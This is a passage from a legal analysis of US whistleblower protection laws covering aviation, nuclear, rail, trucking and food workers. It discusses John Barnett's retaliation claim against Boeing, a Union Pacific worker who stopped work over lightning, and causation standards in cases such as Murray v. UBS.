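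A worker who wins can get reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs, but not punitive damages. Workers also have no "kick-out" right, which would let them take a delayed case to federal court. Each gap makes the other worse, because a large company risks little by waiting while an unemployed worker may run out of money.

Reinstatement is supposed to relieve that pressure, since an employer's objection does not suspend it. But the statute's enforcement clauses refer only to final orders, and OSHA's reinstatement order is preliminary. In *Rollins v. American Airlines*, a worker asked a federal district court to enforce OSHA's reinstatement order. The court refused in June 2006, but an administrative law judge had already dismissed the complaint, so the ruling doesn't settle what a court should do when the complaint has not been dismissed. Advocates quoted by Whistleblower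 Network News cite this gap as one reason AIR21 does not work as Congress intended.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 amended AIR21 so that the FAA may fine a company that has failed to comply with a final order. Whistleblower Network News describes this more broadly, as a power to fine companies that retaliate, but a company that retaliates, loses its case and then complies with the order doesn't face the fine.

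The remedies apply to a company's general rules only if the worker first proves retaliation. In *Hoffman v. NetJets Aviation* (2011), a pilot challenged a rule that required pilots to tell management before they wrote up a safety problem. The ARB held that it could not strike down the rule because the pilot had not proved retaliation. One board member dissented because she would have declared a separate ban on recordings illegal.

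### John Barnett's claim against Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, 17 of them as a quality manager. In November 2010 he moved to the company's factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, which builds the 787 Dreamliner. His lawyers set out his case in a *First Amended Complaint* dated May 4, 2021. The complaint gives only his side, and no judge held a hearing to test its claims.

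According to the complaint, Barnett found in August 2014 that floor fasteners were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring and electrical boxes. He wanted workers to remove the ceiling panels below and clean the wiring. A manager told him this would cost too much, and the company gave the project to someone else. In August 2016 he reported that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles had failed to fire in a test. He was also pressing Boeing to investigate 176 defective parts that had gone missing, and to tell the FAA if it couldn't find them. He says the plant's quality director refused to tell the FAA.

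Barnett claimed that managers punished him with low performance scores, public ridicule and blocked transfers. Some of his evidence came from Boeing's own documents. In his July 2014 review, Boeing criticized him for "using e-mail to express process violations", and in a corrective action plan it told him to use meetings and phone calls instead. These passages are more persuasive than his account of how managers spoke to him, because a quality manager's job is to document violations.

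Boeing's ethics office upheld two of his complaints about broken procedures, in 2014 and 2016, but rejected his complaint that managers had blocked a transfer in retaliation. He learned of the rejection on January 5, 2017. Eight days later, he says, he heard that his name was among 49 in an email titled "Quality Managers to get rid of". He filed a complaint with OSHA on January 16, went on medical leave a week later, and retired on March 1.

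The 90-day limit reached back from January 16 only to October 18, 2016, and most of the events were older. Barnett's lawyers argued that the events formed a single hostile work environment. The Supreme Court had held in a 2002 discrimination case, *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan*, that such a claim is timely if any one of the acts behind it falls within the filing period. Because Barnett had retired, he also had to show "constructive discharge", meaning that conditions had become so bad that he was effectively forced out.

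By the time of the 2021 complaint, the claim had reached the administrative law judges. Barnett's lawyers still quoted AIR21's original wording because the events had all happened before the amendment. The judge refused Boeing's request to dismiss the case, ruling that Barnett had adequately alleged a pattern of retaliation (Fortune, 2024). The ruling decided only that his allegations, if true, would support a claim.

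Barnett gave sworn testimony in Charleston in March 2024, and Boeing's lawyers cross-examined him on March 7. He died on March 9, during a break in the testimony, and the authorities ruled his death a suicide. More than seven years after he filed his complaint, the Labor Department had not scheduled a hearing. Under the trucking law's 210-day rule, he could have taken his case to federal court from August 14, 2017. That would have given him a choice, though a federal lawsuit can also take years.

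His estate continued the claim. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that his family planned to sue Boeing over his death. By May the family and Boeing had reached a settlement, before Boeing had filed an answer. An ALJ approved the dismissal of the retaliation case on August 26, 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that a month later the parties asked a federal judge in Charleston to approve a payment of at least $50,000 for the wrongful death claim, including $20,000 for legal fees. A separate confidential agreement covers all the other claims, so the total Boeing paid is not public.

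Boeing denies that anything it did or failed to do contributed to Barnett's injury or death. It also says that it "took actions several years ago to review and address the issues" he raised. According to his complaint, Boeing attributed the failed oxygen bottles to damage from handling, and later told the FAA that it was conducting a large investigation that included the supplier. Barnett's lawyers called these explanations inconsistent and claimed that the FAA had found his concerns valid. Because the case settled, no judge will decide whether Boeing retaliated.

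### Other claims against Boeing and its suppliers

The Department of Labor's list of AIR21 decisions includes several other claims from aircraft manufacturing. The table shows those from the 2020 to 2024 dockets against Boeing or Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for Boeing. A judge can give a summary decision, which is a ruling without a hearing, when the undisputed facts settle the case.

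| Case | Latest listed result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Baker v. Boeing | Summary decision; complaint dismissed | September 3, 2020 |
| Jahanbin v. Boeing | Summary decision | April 1, 2024 |
| Dean v. Spirit AeroSystems | ALJ sent the case back to OSHA | July 30, 2024 |
| Bickeboeller v. Boeing | Settled, with some terms sealed | October 18, 2024 |
| Leonard v. Spirit AeroSystems | Summary decision for the company | May 2, 2025 |
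| Estate of Barnett v. Boeing | Settled and dismissed | August 26, 2025 |

Judges ruled for the parts makers PCC Aerostructures in December 2025 and Howmet Aerospace in March 2026, both without a hearing. Another judge denied relief to a worker at Atlas Aerospace that month. None of these nine claims has led to a listed order in the worker's favor.

That doesn't show the amendment has failed, because some of the claims may have been weak and a settlement may have paid the worker well. But covering an employer only lets its workers use the complaint process, and they still face the same deadlines, delays and burden of proof as airline staff.

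### The objection that claims are too easy

Airlines can object that AIR21 makes complaints too easy to bring. A worker can start one with a phone call. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, and has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning that it played some part. The airline must then answer OSHA in writing and perhaps defend itself at a hearing. This costs far more than the $1,000 in legal fees it can recover from someone who files in bad faith.

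Some cases support the complaint. Powers, a former employee of Pinnacle Airlines, had four claims against the company before administrative law judges between 2004 and 2006, and lost them all. The appeals continued until 2008, and in February 2009 the Sixth Circuit ordered Powers to get the court's permission before filing any more.

The law already allows some cases to end early. OSHA must dismiss a complaint that doesn't make a basic showing of retaliation. It must also stop investigating if the employer can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. ALJs can dismiss cases as a sanction, as one did in a claim against Air Wisconsin in 2020. A stricter test at the start would spare airlines some weak claims, but it would also exclude workers like Barnett, who may need the company's internal emails to show why managers acted as they did.

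Delay is a better ground for complaint because it also hurts airlines that did nothing wrong. United Airlines waited until January 2026 for an administrative law judge to reject a claim from the 2021 docket.

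## Deciding which reports are protected

A hazard report warns of a danger, whether or not it breaks a rule. A violation report claims that someone has broken, or is about to break, a law, regulation or standard. Many reports are both, such as a warning that a crew is skipping a required weld test. But regulators write many rules only after an accident, so a worker can see a danger that no rule yet covers, especially in a young industry such as AI development.

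Whether the law protects a worker who reports a hazard that isn't a violation depends on the industry. The rail law expressly protects hazard reports. The nuclear law protects them mainly through a vague final clause that judges and OSHA have interpreted broadly. The aviation, food and trucking laws protect only reports about violations, except that the trucking law also protects drivers who refuse to drive a dangerous vehicle.

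### The wording of five laws

The table quotes the words that decide most disputes, from the statutes as OSHA and govinfo publish them.

| Law | Reports | Refusing to work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (section 211) | "notified his employer of an alleged violation"; also "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear safety laws | "refused to engage in any practice made unlawful" by those laws |
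| Aviation (AIR21) | "information relating to any violation or alleged violation" of FAA rules or federal aviation safety law | No clause |
| Rail (FRSA) | "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition"; also conduct that the worker "reasonably believes constitutes a violation" | Refusing to break a safety rule, or to work in "imminent danger of death or serious injury" |
| Trucking (STAA) | A complaint "related to a violation" of truck safety rules | Refusing to drive illegally, or from "a reasonable apprehension of serious injury" |
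| Food (FSMA) | "any act or omission the employee reasonably believes to be a violation" | "objected to, or refused to participate in" a suspected violation |

Under AIR21, the aviation statute, which OSHA reproduces in full, the information only has to relate to an alleged violation, so a mechanic can report a cracked bracket without naming a regulation. But the alleged violation must be of some federal rule. If an engineer reports that a flight control system relies too heavily on one sensor, although the design meets every FAA requirement, AIR21 has no clause that covers the report.

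Congress kept AIR21's violation wording in 2020 when it extended the law to aircraft makers, which employ the engineers most likely to worry that a design is unsafe. The FAA's design rules are broad, so an engineer could often argue that the design breaks one of them. But she would then have to present a judgment about risk as an accusation against her employer.

In *Norris v. Lumbermen's Mutual Casualty* (1989), the First Circuit suggested a rationale for laws that protect only reports of violations. According to the Office of Administrative Law Judges' *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the court thought whistleblowing concerned departures from safety standards, not the standards themselves. On this view, regulators decide how safe a plant must be, and a worker who disagrees should try to persuade them. But a judge in a retaliation case doesn't have to decide how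 safe a plant should be. Deciding whether a worker had good reason to fear a danger is not obviously harder than deciding whether the worker had good reason to suspect a violation.

### Complaints inside the company

The 1978 text of the nuclear law covered people who started a "proceeding", testified in one, or took some other action to carry out the law's purposes. It did not mention reports to an employer, so for the first 14 years workers could not be sure that it protected a warning to their own boss.

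The construction company Brown & Root discharged a quality control inspector who had filed nonconformance reports, which record work that does not meet requirements. The Secretary of Labor found that the company had broken the law, but the Fifth Circuit vacated the Secretary's order in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Judge Jolly wrote that the statute did not protect filing such a report, because the inspector had not been in contact with any government body.

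Other courts disagreed. The Ninth Circuit ruled for an inspector in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), partly because Congress had modeled the nuclear provision on a mine safety law meant to protect workers broadly. It also reasoned that quality control inspectors enforce the NRC's rules, so everything they do is in a sense part of an NRC proceeding. The Tenth Circuit also protected internal complaints, in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985).

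The Fifth Circuit had some support in the text, since "proceeding" usually means a case before an agency or court. But its rule perversely made protection depend on whom the worker told. Rose, the nuclear worker who later missed the filing deadline, had told NRC investigators that an alarm failed to sound during a leak because someone had installed it wrongly. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, that report was protected because it went to the NRC. An inspector who wrote the same thing on a company form had no protection, and the company could fire him before he called the NRC. Yet in a 1996 policy statement, the NRC asked workers to raise concerns with their employer first in most cases.

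The 1992 amendments added notifying an employer to the list of protected acts. Staff at the Office of Administrative Law Judges concluded at the time that this appeared to settle the dispute against the Fifth Circuit. Older claims remained under the old text, however, and their outcome depended on where they arose:

- Macktal, who also had a claim against Brown & Root, waited more than a decade for a hearing. According to the Fifth Circuit, the ALJ who held it in February 1996 ruled that the old law did not protect internal whistleblowing.
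- A Bechtel employee had repeatedly told a supervisor that the procedures for handling contaminated tools could expose workers. Judge Guy (1995), in *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor*, wrote the Eleventh Circuit's opinion, which treated those internal complaints as protected under the same old text.

The amendment changed only the nuclear law. In a 1988 case under the Clean Air Act, the Fifth Circuit appeared to keep its view that internal complaints don't count. Newer laws avoid the problem by listing who can receive a protected report. AIR21 lists the employer and the federal government, the food law adds state attorneys general, and the rail law's clause on violations lists supervisors, regulators and members of Congress.

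None of those lists includes journalists. The nuclear law has no list for most reports, and OSHA treats some warnings to the news media as protected if they could lead to a federal investigation. OSHA also cites a case about a worker who raised a safety issue with coworkers, who then refused to do the work. The 1992 amendment made clear that nuclear workers are protected when they tell their employer, but only about an "alleged violation". A nuclear worker who reports a hazard that breaks no rule still has to rely on the catch-all clause about carrying out the law's purposes.

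### Concerns raised as part of the job

Brown & Root's inspector filed his reports as part of his job. An employer could argue that such routine reports aren't whistleblowing, because whistleblowing means going beyond one's duties. Under that definition, the people a company hires to find faults, including quality managers such as John Barnett at Boeing, would have the least protection.

The food law rules out this argument by protecting workers who report "in the ordinary course of the employee's duties". Section 211 lacks the phrase, but OSHA instructs its investigators to apply the same rule. In one of its examples, a technician at Gulf States Utilities heard that someone had left a ladder in a high-radiation area, where it might endanger the next person to use it. He wrote the standard deficiency report and gave it to his supervisor. The report was protected, even though a coworker had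 spotted the ladder and writing such reports was part of the technician's job.

OSHA also protects nuclear workers who refuse to sign an inspection report if they reasonably believe that signing it would break the law or compromise public safety. An inspector's refusal may be the most effective warning available, since a missing approval is harder to ignore than a memo.

### What the worker has to believe

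Workers generally need a "reasonable belief" that a violation or hazard has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur, but they do not have to be right. The belief must be subjectively reasonable, meaning that the worker actually holds it, and objectively reasonable, meaning that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could hold it too.

The food law uses the words "reasonably believes", as does the rail law's clause on violations. The nuclear law and AIR21 refer instead to an "alleged" violation, but the Labor Department has interpreted them to include the two-part test.

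A machinist at Flowserve, which made pumps, valves and seals for nuclear plants, told colleagues in quality control that certain parts were defective. Although they tested the parts and found nothing wrong, OSHA gives his complaint as an example of activity that the catch-all clause protects. If workers lost their protection for being wrong, they would have to investigate before speaking, often without access to the necessary test equipment or records.

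The objective part of the test is stricter for experts. In OSHA's example, a junior technician at a plutonium facility worries that colleagues are spending their breaks in an area where they risk exposure. The technician's complaint appears reasonable even if the practice turns out to be allowed, but an experienced specialist who deals regularly with NRC inspectors might have to meet a higher standard. The question is still whether a reasonable specialist *could* share the belief, so experts who hold a minority view on a disputed risk should qualify if the view is respectable.

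### How specific a nuclear concern must be

According to OSHA, a nuclear worker's report must be specific enough for the employer to investigate and to understand how it relates to nuclear safety. The worker doesn't need to cite a regulation or use "magic words". OSHA gives the example of a janitor whose report is too vague because he or she refuses to enter parts of a plant and will say only that "it just isn't safe". If the janitor had added that a radiation alarm was flashing there, the employer would have had something to check.

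Some courts have applied a stricter test, asking whether the concern implicated nuclear safety "definitively and specifically", particularly when the worker relies on the catch-all clause. The Sixth Circuit used this test in *American Nuclear Resources v. Department of Labor* (1998) to reject the claim of a worker who had raised questions after a radiation exposure. The court held that the law doesn't cover every passing remark that might conceivably touch on safety.

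The Ninth Circuit went further in *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016). Sanders, a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant, had objected to the severity level the company assigned to an internal problem report. The court ruled against him because it found the link between his objection and a concrete, continuing danger too weak.

The employer in *Sanders* knew exactly what the worker was objecting to, but the court asked how closely the objection related to a danger. That is harder for a worker to judge in advance than whether a complaint is clear. A plant's severity ratings help decide how quickly and thoroughly someone examines a fault, so an argument about a rating can be an argument about safety. But plants produce a great many fault reports, and managers would struggle if every dispute about paperwork could become a federal claim. A better test might be whether the worker explained what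 could go wrong if the rating was too low.

The stricter test also affects hazard reports most, because they depend on the catch-all clause. A worker who can identify a broken rule has an easier case. For example, an employee at an Indiana Michigan Power plant complained that he had to work more hours than the NRC's limits allowed. The Labor Department's appeal board protected him because the limits exist to prevent fatigue that could make the reactor unsafe. Without those limits, he would have had to show how his tiredness might affect the reactor.

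A report can be protected even if the danger doesn't threaten the public. For example, a contractor's employee who complains that poor training could expose people to radiation while they take apart old nuclear weapons is raising a nuclear safety concern. If a nuclear plant worker complains about radiation and a tripping hazard, OSHA investigates under both section 211 and the OSH Act.

### Good faith under the rail law

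A railroad worker who reports a hazard may be protected even without a reasonable belief that the hazard exists. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation*, a conductor complained that supervisors were pressing him to enter false information in a train's computer system, and that the stress was a dangerous distraction. The trial court ruled against him because it did not think he could reasonably have believed this was a hazardous condition. In 2021 the Second Circuit revived his claim, holding that reporting a hazard "in good faith" requires only an honest belief that the hazard exists.

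The text of the statute, on OSHA's website, supports this reading. The clause on reporting violations covers conduct a worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, and the clause on refusing dangerous work depends on what "a reasonable individual" would conclude. The clause on reporting hazards uses neither phrase, and Congress presumably intended the difference.

The law doesn't require a railroad to agree with a worker's report or stop the trains. The railroad has to look into the report or explain why the fear is mistaken. Honest people sometimes report absurd fears, and each report takes time to answer, but that does much less harm than missing a real hazard because a nervous worker kept quiet. Courts outside the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, are free to read the law's wording differently.

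OSHA's regulations for bus and subway workers protect anyone who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition" and omit the words "in good faith". They also apply this protection to contractors, which the rail law's hazard clause does not mention.

### Refusing to work

A refusal stops the job, so it costs the employer more than a report does, and the laws generally require more of the worker. A railroad worker who refuses to work because of a hazard must meet all of these conditions:

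- The worker acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in the same situation would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- The danger is too urgent to remove in any other way.
- The worker has told the railroad about the hazard and the refusal, if possible.

The same conditions apply to inspectors and repair workers who refuse to approve dangerous track or equipment. A separate clause protects workers who refuse to break a federal rail safety rule, and these conditions do not apply to them.

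Section 211 expressly protects workers who refuse a task only if the task is illegal and they have told the employer why. Refusing a legal but dangerous task comes under the catch-all clause. OSHA gives the example of a worker on a retubing project at a nuclear plant who sees dust, learns that the previous night's crew wore respirators, and stops work when the employer denies him a dust mask. The law protects him if his fear is honest and reasonable and the employer gives no adequate explanation.

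Protection for refusing unsafe work can end during the same shift. If a safety foreman takes air samples, finds no contamination and explains the result, the worker must go back to work unless he has reasonable grounds to doubt the test. Employers therefore have good reason to answer a refusal with evidence, because it may resolve the worker's fear, and a worker who still refuses is in a much weaker position.

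Truck drivers can refuse to drive if driving would break a safety rule, or if they reasonably fear serious injury because of the vehicle's hazardous condition. They must first have asked the employer to fix the hazard, without success. The statute requires this only for refusals based on fear of injury, but OSHA requires it for both kinds.

The best-known dispute over these words began on a freezing night in January 2009, when the trailer brakes on Alphonse Maddin's truck locked up on an Illinois highway. The heater in his cab was broken. Maddin reported the problem and waited for hours, while his employer, TransAm Trucking, told him not to leave the trailer. He then unhitched it and drove off to get warm, and TransAm fired him.

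The law protects a driver who "refuses to operate a vehicle", but Maddin had driven his truck. In 2016 the Tenth Circuit still upheld the Labor Department's decision in his favor, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the department's broader reading of "operate", under which Maddin had refused to use the truck as his employer demanded. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, dissented because he thought the law did not protect a driver who drove away against orders.

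The majority's reading makes more sense as safety policy, but the majority reached it by deferring to the department. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, so a future court could side with Gorsuch. A law that protected workers who refuse a dangerous *instruction* would avoid the problem.

### The Union Pacific lightning case

A recent rail case tests the difference between a hazard and a violation. *OSHA Orders Railroad to Reinstate Fired Worker* (Hale, 2026) describes the events as OSHA found them. A Union Pacific yardman in North Little Rock, Arkansas, told managers there was lightning nearby and cited safety guidelines from OSHA and the government's weather agency, NOAA. He called a safety stand-down, or pause in work, and refused to continue until the storm had passed. The railroad removed him from service within minutes, accused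 him of insubordination and fired him on May 30, 2024.

On June 10, 2026, OSHA ordered Union Pacific to clear the incident from the worker's record and pay at least $304,869 in back wages, lost benefits and damages, plus his legal fees. Hale's headline suggests he was also to be reinstated, but neither that article nor Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns* (2026) lists reinstatement among the terms. Union Pacific has objected and asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge, so the order is not final.

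The yardman cited guidelines, which are usually advisory. If he reasonably believed that a federal rail safety rule required work to stop, he could have relied on the clauses about reporting violations and refusing to commit them. Otherwise, he would have had to rely on the hazard clauses. Neither article reports which clauses OSHA applied.

His warning to managers should be easier to protect. He needed only an honest belief, or at most a reasonable one, that he was reporting a "hazardous safety or security condition", and lightning near people working outdoors among steel rails and railcars easily fits that description.

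The refusal is harder to assess. He did notify managers, and because lightning can kill and nobody can switch it off, waiting indoors is the obvious way to remove the danger. But it is unclear whether the lightning was close enough for a reasonable person to see an *imminent* danger, or whether he had a reasonable alternative, such as work under cover. The articles do not report how far away the lightning was or Union Pacific's position on these points. The railroad might also argue that it punished the refusal and not the warning, in which case the outcome would depend on the stricter test. Whether a judge accepts that distinction is a question of causation.

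Employers may be able to challenge the hearing itself. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas, vacated a $220,000 Labor Department award against another railroad, BNSF, because the company was entitled to a jury trial, according to Law360's *8th Circ. Vacates DOL Penalty In BNSF Retaliation Row*.

### The same storm under other laws

The table shows the most likely result if other outdoor workers faced the same storm, gave the same warning and stopped work for the same reason. Each result is based on the wording of the law for that industry.

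| Worker | Warning about lightning | Stopping work |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad yardman | Protected if honest | Protected if the danger is imminent and there is no reasonable alternative |
| Truck driver at a depot | Protected only if it relates to a violation of truck safety rules | Probably not protected |
| Fueler on an airport ramp | Protected only if it relates to a suspected violation of aviation safety law | No refusal clause |
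| Laborer at a commercial nuclear plant | Protected only if the storm threatens nuclear safety | Protected only if the storm threatens nuclear safety |
| Loader at a food warehouse | Not protected | Not protected |

The truck driver's claim fails because the statute, as OSHA reproduces it, covers fear of injury "because of the vehicle's hazardous safety or security condition". A storm, unlike Maddin's frozen brakes, is not a condition of the vehicle. The driver would have a stronger claim if the storm brought heavy rain, because a federal rule requires truckers to stop when bad weather makes visibility or traction dangerous enough. Refusing to drive would then be refusing to break a rule. That rule would be less likely to help the driver in a dry thunderstorm.

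The airport fueler's warning about lightning would be protected if the fueler could reasonably believe that an FAA rule forbade fueling an aircraft in those conditions. AIR21 doesn't expressly protect refusing to work, but a refusal can still be part of a protected dispute, as it was for Hirst, the Southeast Airlines pilot who would not fly without written confirmation of his aircraft's maximum weight. The fueler should therefore explain the suspected violation before refusing to fuel the aircraft. A fueler who complains only about the risk of being struck has made a workplace safety complaint, which AIR21 doesn't cover.

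At a commercial nuclear plant, whether section 211 protects a laborer's complaint about lightning depends on what the lightning could hit. If it threatens only the laborer, section 211 doesn't apply. If the laborer is helping a crane lift a container of spent fuel and warns that a strike could make the crane drop it, the catch-all clause probably does. The laborer would have to mention the container, because "it isn't safe out here" might not be specific enough. At a national laboratory that a contractor runs for DOE, section 211 would cover the complaint even if the lightning threatened only the laborer, as it covers the one about trailing electrical cords.

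The food loader has the weakest position, because the food law concerns violations of food safety law, not dangers to the people who handle food. If the storm cut power to the refrigerators and the loader refused to ship spoiled milk, the same law would protect the refusal.

Workers who fall outside their industry's law can turn to the OSH Act. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule under that act that protects some refusals to work, on conditions much like those in the rail law. The loader could therefore have a good argument for refusing to work because of the lightning, but would have only 30 days to file a complaint, while the yardman has 180.

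## Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

An employer accused of retaliation holds most of the evidence about its motives. Congress has tried to offset this by giving the worker a light burden of proof and the employer a heavy one. The nuclear, aviation, rail, trucking, pipeline, food and consumer-product laws all use the same two-step test.

### The four elements and the employer's defense

Judge Wynn (2026), in *Exclusive Jets, LLC v. United States Department of Labor*, set out what a worker must prove to win an aviation claim. The worker has to show that each of these points is more likely true than not:

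1. The worker engaged in protected activity, such as reporting a violation.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer took some unfavorable action against the worker.
4. The protected activity was a contributing factor in that action.

The employer can still avoid liability if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity. Showing that it *could* have done so is not enough, since most employees have done something a determined manager could use as grounds for dismissal.

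The private jet operator Exclusive Jets fired the pilot Michael Jones in February 2019. Pilots have to record mechanical defects in a logbook, but under the Administrative Review Board's decisions a logbook entry by itself is not necessarily protected. Jones made ten entries in his last days of flying, and he also emailed a list of the defects to maintenance staff and executives and warned them about a test flight in bad weather. The Fourth Circuit held that this was more than enough for protection. OSHA treats a nuclear technician's routine deficiency report as protected, so a pilot who only fills in the logbook is in a weaker position, and it is prudent for a pilot to email the defects as well.

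Knowledge is usually easy to show when the worker wrote to the people who made the decision. Exclusive Jets argued that only the managers' perception of Jones's conduct mattered. According to the Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, the ARB disagreed because this would let an employer punish a worker for any report it chose to regard as unprotected.

The unfavorable action can be much milder than a firing. In a case against Nicholas Air, another private jet operator, a 15-day unpaid suspension was enough.

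### But-for causation in ordinary employment law

Other American employment laws often put a heavier burden on the worker. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court required workers who claim retaliation for complaining about discrimination to prove "but-for" causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted against them if they had not complained. *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) had set the same rule for age discrimination. The *Radiall Application Extension* (2026), an employer's Supreme Court filing in a medical-leave case, calls but-for causation the "traditional" standard. The OSH Act also requires it.

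Under either test, the judge may have to decide what the employer would have done if the worker had kept quiet. The tests differ in who has to prove this and how strong the proof must be.

Nuclear cases once followed a third approach, from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a case about a school board that declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticized its policy. The worker had to prove that the protected activity was a "motivating factor", and the employer then had to prove only that it would probably have taken the same action anyway. In 1992 Congress replaced both parts of that test for nuclear workers. According to the Office of Administrative Law Judges, Representative Ford said the aim was to give whistleblowers more protection.

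The table shows how much the choice of rule can matter in a case where a report played some part in a firing, but the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the employer would have fired the worker anyway. Courts set no figure for "clear and convincing", so the table uses about 75%, a common rule of thumb.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causation (*Nassar*) | Worker: the firing probably would not have happened without the report | Worker loses |
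| *Mt. Healthy*, used in nuclear cases before 1992 | Worker: the report was a motivating factor. Employer: it probably would have fired the worker anyway | Worker loses |
| Discrimination claims under Title VII, the main civil rights law for employment, since 1991 | The same, but the employer's proof only limits the remedy | Worker wins a ruling and perhaps legal fees, but no job or damages |
| Nuclear, aviation, rail and similar laws | Worker: the report was a contributing factor. Employer: clear and convincing proof that it would have fired the worker anyway | Worker wins in full |

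An employer that meets the higher standard owes the worker nothing, but an employer that proves the same point in a Title VII discrimination case has still broken the law. Some employers prefer the but-for rule even where a whistleblower program has rejected it. A contractor in a case before the Department of Energy (2026) argued that the worker should have to meet it because the department's definition of retaliation contains the words "but for".

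### The evidence that decides causation

Workers usually have to prove causation from timing, unequal treatment, changing explanations and departures from the company's normal practice, and Jones's case involved all of these.

Jones's removal closely followed his reports. On February 7, 2019, while Jones was writing up defects in his assigned aircraft, a manager emailed colleagues that if he did not make his flights that day, "we will send him home". The next day Jones's wife told him he had no more flights scheduled, and by the end of the month he was out of a job. The ARB found no event between his reports and his removal that could have explained the removal. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether timing alone would have been enough, because it had stronger evidence.

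That evidence came from the company's director of operations, Jon Heuman, who testified that a "secondary reason" for the firing was "malicious compliance". He meant that Jones had saved up defects and reported them when a delay suited him. The administrative law judge found no credible evidence that Jones had held anything back, so this secondary reason amounted to Jones's reporting of defects. Heuman also said that the company had counseled other pilots about malicious compliance, but not Jones.

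Exclusive Jets told Jones he was not "a good fit". In the litigation it argued that years of poor performance and conflicts with colleagues had "come to a head" and that it had run out of first officers willing to fly with him. The company's conduct did not fit these explanations, although they don't strictly contradict each other. It had no record of the warnings, retraining or discipline that normally precede a dismissal for poor performance. It had promoted Jones to captain five months after his only negative evaluation. It also never tried moving him to its other crew rotation, which had at least six first officers who had never flown with him.

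Employers often commit to an explanation early. According to FindLaw, a pilot named Clemmons accused the airline Ameristar of retaliation in April 2003, and the next month Ameristar sent OSHA a position statement that cited an email as one reason for firing him. A worker can compare such a statement with what the company said at the time of the firing or what it told the unemployment benefits agency.

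Exclusive Jets had some grounds for firing Jones. Several first officers had complained about him, and a senior pilot had recommended firing him a year earlier. The ALJ accepted that the company probably could have fired him even if he had made no reports, but found no clear and convincing proof that it would have. Jones might well have lost under a but-for test.

OSHA had dismissed his complaint for lack of evidence. He won only after both sides exchanged documents and witnesses testified at a hearing, so a stricter test at the start might have ended a good claim.

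Suspicion alone will not get a worker a hearing. According to a Department of Labor summary, the ARB said in a December 2025 ruling that a worker can win even if the employer's stated reasons are true, as long as the protected activity also contributed to the employer's decision. The worker in that case lost without a hearing because he offered no specific facts suggesting that it had. A pilot who accused Asia Pacific Airlines of giving a prospective employer inaccurate records also lost without a hearing, and the ARB upheld that result in May 2025.

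### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray sued the Swiss bank UBS under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, claiming it had fired him for whistleblowing. The act is a corporate fraud law that borrows its burdens of proof from AIR21. UBS said it had let him go in a large round of layoffs. In 2020 a jury found for Murray, who was awarded $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 in other damages, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit SOX Whistleblower Claims Require Retaliatory Intent*.

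The Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that the worker must prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a worker doesn't have to prove intent to retaliate because the two-step test already separates lawful reasons from unlawful ones. It said personnel decisions should not be based even slightly on protected whistleblowing.

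Whether whistleblowers must prove retaliatory intent matters in safety work because managers who punish a report often feel no hostility toward the person who made it. An airline manager might like a mechanic, accept that his write-ups are all honest, and still replace him because they delay flights. If the mechanic had to prove retaliatory intent, the airline could argue that it only wanted its flights to leave on time.

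The ruling applied directly to rail workers because the rail law uses the same test. The Eighth Circuit had held in *Kuduk v. BNSF Railway* (2014) that a rail worker must prove intentional retaliation. The circuit includes Arkansas, where Union Pacific fired the yardman who stopped work because of lightning.

Murray has since lost his verdict. On remand, UBS challenged the trial judge's definition of a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In February 2025 a divided panel of the Second Circuit agreed that the definition was wrong and ordered a new trial. Judge Michael Park wrote that a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the firing, and that merely influencing it is not enough, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The ruling also threw out a $1.77 million award for Murray's legal bills. On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court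 declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

Murray's lawyers said in the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other circuits use the definition the Second Circuit rejected. The Fourth Circuit applied that definition in Jones's case in April 2026. The disputed words come from AIR21, so an airline mechanic at Kennedy Airport in New York may now face a stricter test than a Boeing inspector in South Carolina.

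Judge Park has a point about "tended". Read literally, it lets jurors find for a worker because whistleblowing is the kind of thing that gets people fired, without deciding whether it got this person fired. His distinction between influencing a decision and helping to cause it is much less convincing, because in ordinary English a report that influenced a decision contributed to it. The distinction also fits awkwardly with the Supreme Court's "not even a little bit".

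UBS called the dispute "pure semantics". Murray's lawyers replied in the *Murray Cert Reply* (2025) that a court would hardly throw out a verdict over semantics. The wording probably matters most in jury trials, where jurors have only the definition to guide them. An administrative law judge must write down the evidence connecting the report to the punishment, which makes it harder to rely on a mere tendency.

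### A rail worker who proved causation and lost

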